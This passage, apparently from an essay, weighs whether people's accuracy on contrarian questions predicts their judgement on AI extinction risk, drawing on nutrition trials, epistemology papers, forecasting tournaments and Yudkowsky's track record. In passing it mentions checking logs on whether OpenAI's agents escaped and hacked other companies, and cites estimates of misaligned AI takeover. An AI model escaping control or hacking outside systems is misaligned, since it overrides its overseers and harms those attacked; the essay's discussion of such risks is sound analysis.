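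Alexander nonetheless concluded that "Taubes is wrong", because the best studies suggested that cutting refined carbohydrates does little more for weight than cutting other high-calorie foods. Most later trials support that conclusion. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2016) kept 17 overweight or obese men on research wards and switched them to a very-low-carbohydrate diet with the same number of calories. Their insulin fell, as the theory predicts, but they did not lose body fat any faster. In the DIETFITS trial, Christopher Gardner and colleagues (2018) assigned 609 adults to a low-fat or low-carbohydrate diet for a year. The low-fat group lost 5.3 kilograms on average and the low-carbohydrate group lost 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But both groups were supposed to avoid sugar and refined flour, so the trial is a better test of low-carbohydrate dieting than of Taubes's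 exact claim. One trial by Cara Ebbeling, David Ludwig and colleagues (2018), however, found that people who had lost weight burned about 200 more calories a day on a low-carbohydrate diet, though other researchers dispute this result.

Taubes did better on official dietary advice. Alexander quoted Ludwig and another leading nutrition scientist, who wrote in 2015 that the committee advising on the American guidelines had reversed almost forty years of policy by dropping the emphasis on cutting total fat. Hallquist had mocked several claims that such experts now accepted. Alexander also defended the claim about millions of deaths. He wrote that obesity kills about 370,000 people a year, so the figure is no exaggeration if thirty years of bad guidelines made obesity even 10% worse. That works out to about 1.1 million deaths, but the 10% is an assumption.

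His overall score for Taubes was 50% wrong, 25% right but already well known, and 25% right and little known. He called this "not a bad record for a contrarian", though he took off points for misrepresentation. The well-known claims were not contrarian. If experts rejected all the wrong claims, an outsider who adopted all of Taubes's contrarian views would have been right about one in three.

Hallquist also argued more generally that finding flaws in experts only helps someone who has a way to do better. Alexander answered with an example from his own work. Two of the top psychiatrists in his state, both his mentors, would give him opposite answers to the same question while a patient waited, each sure that the research supported them. "I don't want to defy experts, I want to give experts better tools", he wrote. He also called Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time". Alexander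 was right that Hallquist had misreported Yudkowsky in several places. But Alexander didn't argue that the answers to the test questions were certain, and on the one subject where he could check a contrarian's claims himself, he found a very mixed record.

### Choosing advisers by one's own answers

Suppose a man wrongly believes that vaccines cause autism, and regards this as obvious. He looks for doctors willing to say so and trusts them on other medical questions. They confirm his other errors and add new ones, and each error makes the next bad adviser look more credible. He has followed Yudkowsky's procedure correctly, but he used his own mistaken beliefs to choose his advisers.

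The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes this trap in "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers". He argues that on some subjects, which he calls cognitive islands, only an expert can recognise an expert. A person who can't judge chess can still see who wins, but moral philosophy has no such public test. Nguyen doesn't think outsiders are helpless on these subjects, but they risk a "runaway echo chamber", in which a beginner with bad judgement picks bad experts, who make the beginner's judgement worse. Many-worlds and zombies look like cognitive islands, since rival interpretations of quantum mechanics predict broadly the same experimental results and nobody could ever examine a zombie. Nutrition is not one, because researchers can run trials, even if they are slow and messy.

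Expertise helps but doesn't remove the problem. A commenter in 2009 recommended becoming an expert in something and then judging people by what they say about it. Another cited Bertrand Russell, who found Hegel's remarks on the philosophy of mathematics to be nonsense and so discounted the rest of Hegel. Russell had said that Hegel thought calculus needs infinitesimals (infinitely small quantities), but a third reader checked and found that one of the longest parts of Hegel's *Science of Logic* argues against them. Russell knew far more mathematics than Hegel, but he still seems to have judged work he hadn't read. The blogger omnizoid judges Yudkowsky the same way, on subjects omnizoid knows about, but the verdict partly depends on omnizoid's view that the argument from zombies is convincing.

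Adam Elga's "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007) gives the best philosophical defence of judging people in this way. Elga holds that when two people are equally likely to be right about something, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. This seems to rule out firm opinions on controversial subjects. Elga answers with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those other questions, so she has no reason to consider Beth equally reliable about abortion and needn't give her opinion equal weight.

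Ann's reasoning is sensible, and everyone needs some of it, but it supports the contrarian test less than it first seems to. Elga's example depends on the other questions being closely linked to the one in dispute, and such a link is hard to find between many-worlds and AI risk. Zombies are a better candidate, since both subjects concern minds and machines. But Chalmers gives the "wrong" answer about zombies, and he published a long paper in 2010 arguing that an explosion of machine intelligence deserves to be taken seriously. Beth can also reason the same way about Ann, so Elga's explanation of why Ann may stay confident doesn't help a stranger decide which of them to believe.

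### Copied answers

A test also stops working once people know the answers. One commenter told Yudkowsky that he was "encouraging rationalist posers to signal agreement". Somebody replied that obviously nobody should use these questions to poll LessWrong readers. In response, another asked whether he was holding some questions in reserve.

This problem could arise even if everyone is sincere. A commenter described followers of Yudkowsky who pick up all his opinions, three of them correct and two wrong. In the imagined poll, they would form a tight cluster of people who pass every test question and share some further views, and the statistics would look the same as if each of them had reached those views independently through careful thinking. Another reader suggested also asking respondents whom they know, which would help distinguish copied opinions from independent ones.

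Excluding LessWrong readers was a good solution for a survey of ten thousand intellectuals. It is less useful now, because most of the people whose judgement on AI is in question have read the posts.

### A rule that doesn't start from one's own views

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford, offered an alternative on LessWrong in "Common sense as a prior" (2013). He proposed that people should believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would choose the coalition by signs of good judgement that very many people would accept, such as success in science, business or other demanding work, rather than by agreement with one's own views. Someone with a strange idea can still hold it, but should expect to be able to convince a good share of such people by showing them the evidence.

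This rule avoids the circularity, but in 2009 it would have given an outsider little reason to worry about AI, and Yudkowsky would say that this is exactly the kind of error he was trying to prevent. It also asks people to guess how others would react to their evidence, and most people with strange ideas overestimate how favorable the reaction would be. Still, the rule's conclusions can change with events. By 2023, when leading AI scientists signed the statement on extinction, it supported the modest claim about AI risk, but it has never supported the strong claim, because many well-informed people have heard that claim and still reject it.

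### The same inference in reverse

Critics also judge the AI warning by the people associated with it. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public letter saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan (2026) argues in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that we need to understand the subculture behind this warning to weigh it. He describes workshops that former participants call coercive, a splinter group whose members have been linked to six deaths, and a blogger hostile to democracy whose ideas reached powerful people.

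Rationalists have faced versions of this criticism for years. LessWrong's *criticisms of the rationalist movement* lists the charge that rationalists are associated with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, and notes that Yudkowsky and Alexander have both explicitly rejected it. When a *New York Times* article portrayed rationalism as a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, cheerfully agreed, in the sense that some people taught to think for themselves will think bad things. In 2015, Alexander drew a comparison with Isaac Newton, who was right about gravity even though he also looked for the secrets of the universe in the dimensions of Solomon's Temple.

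The example of Newton is a good answer for claims that anyone can check. People can use logs and investigations to check whether OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked other companies, whatever happened at a workshop in California. They can also judge an argument set out in full by its premises. The community's conduct doesn't count against Hinton either, because he came to his view from outside it.

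A group's conduct matters more when outsiders have to take its word for something. If Yudkowsky says that he has thought about a problem for twenty years and sees no way out, his listeners are relying on his judgement, so evidence about his judgement is relevant. So is evidence about how an organisation treats inconvenient criticism, if it is asking for the power to decide which AI systems are safe. The failing has to involve the ability or honesty that the listener is relying on, so holding an odd midwinter ceremony doesn't count. Duncan describes one at which the organiser's voice broke as he told nearly five hundred people that he didn't think they would make it. That account supports Coxon's claim that such people are sincere, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

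Duncan's most useful evidence is about whether warnings about AI are independent. He writes that the subculture's alumni staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what "AI safety" means. If so, a warning from all three is weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be, just as matching answers are weaker evidence when people copied them from each other.

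A list of scandals has the same weakness as a list of successful predictions, because someone chose what to put on it. To learn much from it, an outsider would need to know how often similar things happen in other communities of the same size and age. Critics who infer bad judgement about AI from bad judgement elsewhere also assume, as Yudkowsky did, that judgement carries over between subjects. They can reply, as one commenter did in 2009, that bad beliefs are easy to pick up and tend to occur together, while good ones take years of work in a single field. On that view, a contrarian's errors would be stronger evidence about their other opinions than their successes are.

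## Does being right elsewhere predict being right about AI risk?

Nobody has run the poll Yudkowsky imagined, but psychologists and forecasting researchers have collected some evidence on whether judgement carries over between subjects.

### Do contrarian views go together, and how often are they right?

Yudkowsky guessed that belief in World Trade Center conspiracy theories is linked to belief in homeopathy, and he could have cited the sociologist Ted Goertzel in support. In 1994, Goertzel published a survey that asked 348 people in New Jersey about ten conspiracy theories, and found that those who believed one tended to believe others. Emilio Lobato and colleagues (2014) came closer to Yudkowsky's guess, finding that university students who believed in conspiracy theories were also more likely to accept pseudoscience and the paranormal. So there seems to be a c-factor, at least for ideas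 that most scientists consider false.

A correlation like this can mislead, though. Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton (2012) found that students who thought Princess Diana had faked her death were slightly more likely to think someone had murdered her. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) later showed that such results come largely from people who reject both stories. Yudkowsky's imagined poll could mislead in the same way. A dimension that looks like contrarian thinking could mostly separate people who dismiss every strange idea from people who don't.

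Nicholas Light and colleagues (2022) compared Americans' views with the scientific consensus on seven subjects, including vaccines, genetically modified food, nuclear power and homeopathy. The people most opposed to the consensus rated their own understanding highest and scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge, although the pattern was weaker on politically divisive subjects. When someone disagrees with scientists, their confidence is therefore a poor reason to trust them.

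None of this rules out a correct subgroup, because the researchers chose subjects on which they considered the contrarian answer wrong. Someone who had rightly rejected the consensus on another subject had no chance to show it. An average can also hide a small group that does better. Suppose 5% of contrarians are right about their unusual claims 60% of the time, and the other 95% are right 10% of the time. The average would be 12.5%, and a researcher who measured only that would not notice the better group.

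One commenter on "Contrarian Status Catch-22", the Yudkowsky post that led to his proposal, wanted to know that average, perhaps calculated from contrarians of a century ago. The commenter suspected that it would be "far too low to justify such smugness", even among people with high IQs. Michael Vassar, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, replied that this was "simply wrong" about contrarians whose arguments had withstood criticism from other people who argued well. He conceded that he would need to explain this in detail. Neither listed any names. Vassar's condition is also hard for an outsider to apply, because finding out whose arguments withstood good criticism takes most of the work of judging the arguments.

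*Losing Faith In Contrarianism* (2024) is by a blogger who once took many contrarians seriously and would have bet 2 to 1 that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. After reading the debates in more depth, the blogger changed sides on the lab leak and would bet 9 to 1 against Hanson's view that medicine does little for health. The blogger also found Bryan Caplan's case against education and Alexey Guzey's case against sleep unconvincing. The blogger thinks a provocative idea needs only a few articulate supporters to spread, while hardly anyone reads the dull reviews that support the usual view.

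These are one person's verdicts on a handful of topics, and readers disputed some of them, including the one on Hanson. One reader pointed out that articulate, correct contrarians win people over, and then nobody calls them contrarians. Distrust of small psychology studies and the modest AI-risk claim have both won people over and are no longer considered contrarian. Any survey of current contrarian views will therefore miss some of the contrarians' best work.

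Another reader agreed that contrarians are wrong more often than academics but thought they were still worth listening to, because when they are right, they are right "big-time". That might be a reason to take their investment advice, since one large success can pay for many failures, but it doesn't make their next claim more likely to be true.

### Does accuracy carry over between subjects?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), considers how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. He thinks their track records may be the novice's best evidence, because events can turn a claim that only specialists could assess into one that anybody can check. Most people can't calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date, but they can look at the sky that day. Outsiders can't check the strong AI-risk claim this way, because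 the deciding event would come too late to help them. They have to rely on people's records on other questions, so they need to know how far skill on those questions carries over to AI risk.

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence that accuracy on some topics extends to others at all. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran it between 2011 and 2015, in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events, and each year the organisers put the most accurate into elite teams of superforecasters. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions and many topics. The Slate Star Codex *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's *Superforecasting*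 gives a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. Luck would not produce that consistency, although working with other good forecasters may have helped.

The forecasters clearly had a skill that worked on more than one subject. But the questions looked only a few weeks to several months ahead, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes, and forecasters could do well without defying expert opinion. Muehlhauser later reviewed the literature on long-range forecasting and found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, as *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* notes.

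In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They forecast events up to the end of the century and tried to persuade one another, earning money if they succeeded. The institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

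This is the nearest thing anyone has to Yudkowsky's poll, because the same people answered many questions, events settled some of them, and the organisers could see how the accurate forecasters answered the rest. By the time of the institute's later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The best short-term forecasters were about as likely as the worst to give a high estimate of AI risk, so an outsider can't use short-term accuracy to choose between high and low estimates.

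The result might have been weak even if some participants had better judgement about AI. The most and least accurate of the main groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to compare with anything else. A commenter on the institute's announcement also quoted the institute's finding that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both camps expect the same things over the next few years, we can't use what happens in those years to tell which camp is right about the rest of the century.

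AI progress surprised both groups. Superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The experts were also more worried about AI, so a defender of the correct contrarian cluster could argue that the people who were better at predicting AI progress were also right about its danger.

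But the experts were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air was about 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was about 32 times too high. The tournament had different experts for different fields, but the pattern suggests that specialists expect fast change in their own subject, so their accuracy depends on whether it comes.

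The tournament did find that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. If Yudkowsky's statistical method were applied to these answers, the first dimension might measure general pessimism.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers suspect that people look harder for confirming evidence when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. That could also explain why the sceptics did not change their views.

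Some other skilled forecasters are much more worried than the typical superforecaster. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites 13 members of Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record. They put the chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at about 0.4%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover need not mean extinction, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Both groups earned their reputations by forecasting well, so an outsider who wanted to defer to good forecasters would still have to choose between them.

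### Yudkowsky's own record on technology

Since general forecasting skill helps so little, an outsider might look at Yudkowsky's own predictions about dangerous technology. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected six examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Two have clearly failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and expected people to misuse it catastrophically unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

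The most useful example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, because it was about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could reprogram itself, without needing much computing power. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by a factor of 100 billion billion in not much more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks AI's progress has been closer to Hanson's view, since it has depended on huge amounts of computing and data.

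Garfinkel's other complaints are harder to score. He thinks Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time. He also thinks Yudkowsky later relied too heavily on mathematical results about rational choice, and never publicly took his failed predictions into account. A reader who finds Yudkowsky's arguments convincing will not count the first two as errors.

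Garfinkel labelled his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. One defender was still annoyed and compared the nanotechnology forecast to a high-school essay. The defender pointed out that Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote before 2002 on his website, and that the 2001 forecast included the words "only a guess". Another reader correctly answered that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from the record, but people who visibly learn from a mistake are less likely to repeat it. When asked for signs that Yudkowsky had learned, the defender quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky pokes fun at "a certain teenaged futurist" and says that almost nobody put probabilities on such forecasts in 1999.

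A different reader argued that anyone who breaks new ground will make large mistakes, and that people with cleaner records have often claimed very little. On this view, outsiders should correct Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence, perhaps cutting a 90% estimate to 45%, but still give his ideas a lot of weight. This is good advice for choosing what to read, but people deciding how to spend money need the numbers to be roughly right. Someone else in the exchange had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. At that figure, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic loses 99.99% of its value, compared with half at 50%, because it matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway.

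Garfinkel later accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it, and that he might remove the example about rational choice. He said he had been reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the community's history, and had used the examples that came to mind.

He stood by his claim that Yudkowsky is prone to dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also replied to people who credit Yudkowsky because so many experts have moved towards his view. Suppose that in 2020 someone had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates but stayed much closer to 0% than to 50%. That person may have noticed something important and still have been badly overconfident.

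### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's best-documented success is a numerical forecast. In 2021 he argued at length with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected AI to improve more smoothly, and they looked for a disagreement they could soon test. Christiano published the terms in February 2022. He put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind then reached that standard by solving five of the six problems. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and neither system solved it.

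Yudkowsky won the bet and did better than both groups in the 2022 tournament, but the odds limit how much credit he should get. Neither he nor Christiano had thought a gold medal likely. If Yudkowsky gave it exactly 16% and Christiano exactly 8%, the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress over Christiano's. Someone who thought the two pictures equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, or 67%, and someone who gave Yudkowsky's 25% should move to 40%.

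The bet was also about how quickly AI would improve, so it could not test Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky about how dangerous AI would be. Christiano, who lost the bet, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, which means he accepted the modest AI-risk claim and rejected the strong one.

### The same test for a sceptic

Luu did the same for Ed Zitron, a writer whom many AI sceptics cite, but took more care over which predictions to include. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and removed untestable claims. He also left out a forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu thought the prediction was almost bound to come true.

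Luu judged Zitron wrong about roughly everything that remained, and found the reasoning no better. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said Google's chief executive deserved to be fired for forecasting that its Gemini AI would reach 500 million users. It later reached 750 million. Luu expects his post to contain errors and has already corrected one, but Zitron's record would still be poor unless the post contained a great many.

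Some of Zitron's fans reply that people who hype AI have been wrong too. Luu agrees, but says that this doesn't make Zitron any less wrong. Similarly, neither Zitron's nor Yudkowsky's failed predictions make the other man right.

Luu also discusses the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who may be a closer comparison for Yudkowsky. Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1960s and said in 1971 that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. In 2015 he said that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Unlike Ehrlich, Yudkowsky has disowned his early forecasts. But he has twice expected a new technology to cause human extinction, first nanotechnology and then AI, and he was wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive. AI is arriving, which makes his warning about it much harder to dismiss.

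### What three well-known thinkers say about AI

The public statements of three well-known people illustrate how the 2009 test works on AI, though three is too few to count as a sample. David Deutsch, who has defended many-worlds for decades, argues that a true artificial general intelligence would be a person, as capable of good and bad ideas as anyone else, and that trying to restrict its thinking would be a form of slavery. Sean Carroll, a physicist who wrote a popular book in favour of many-worlds and rejects zombies, said on his podcast in 2023 that language models don't think as people do, and he was sceptical of warnings about extinction. Chalmers, who thinks zombies are possible, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. An outsider who used Yudkowsky's questions to choose an adviser from the three would have passed over Chalmers, who came closest to agreeing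 with Yudkowsky about AI.
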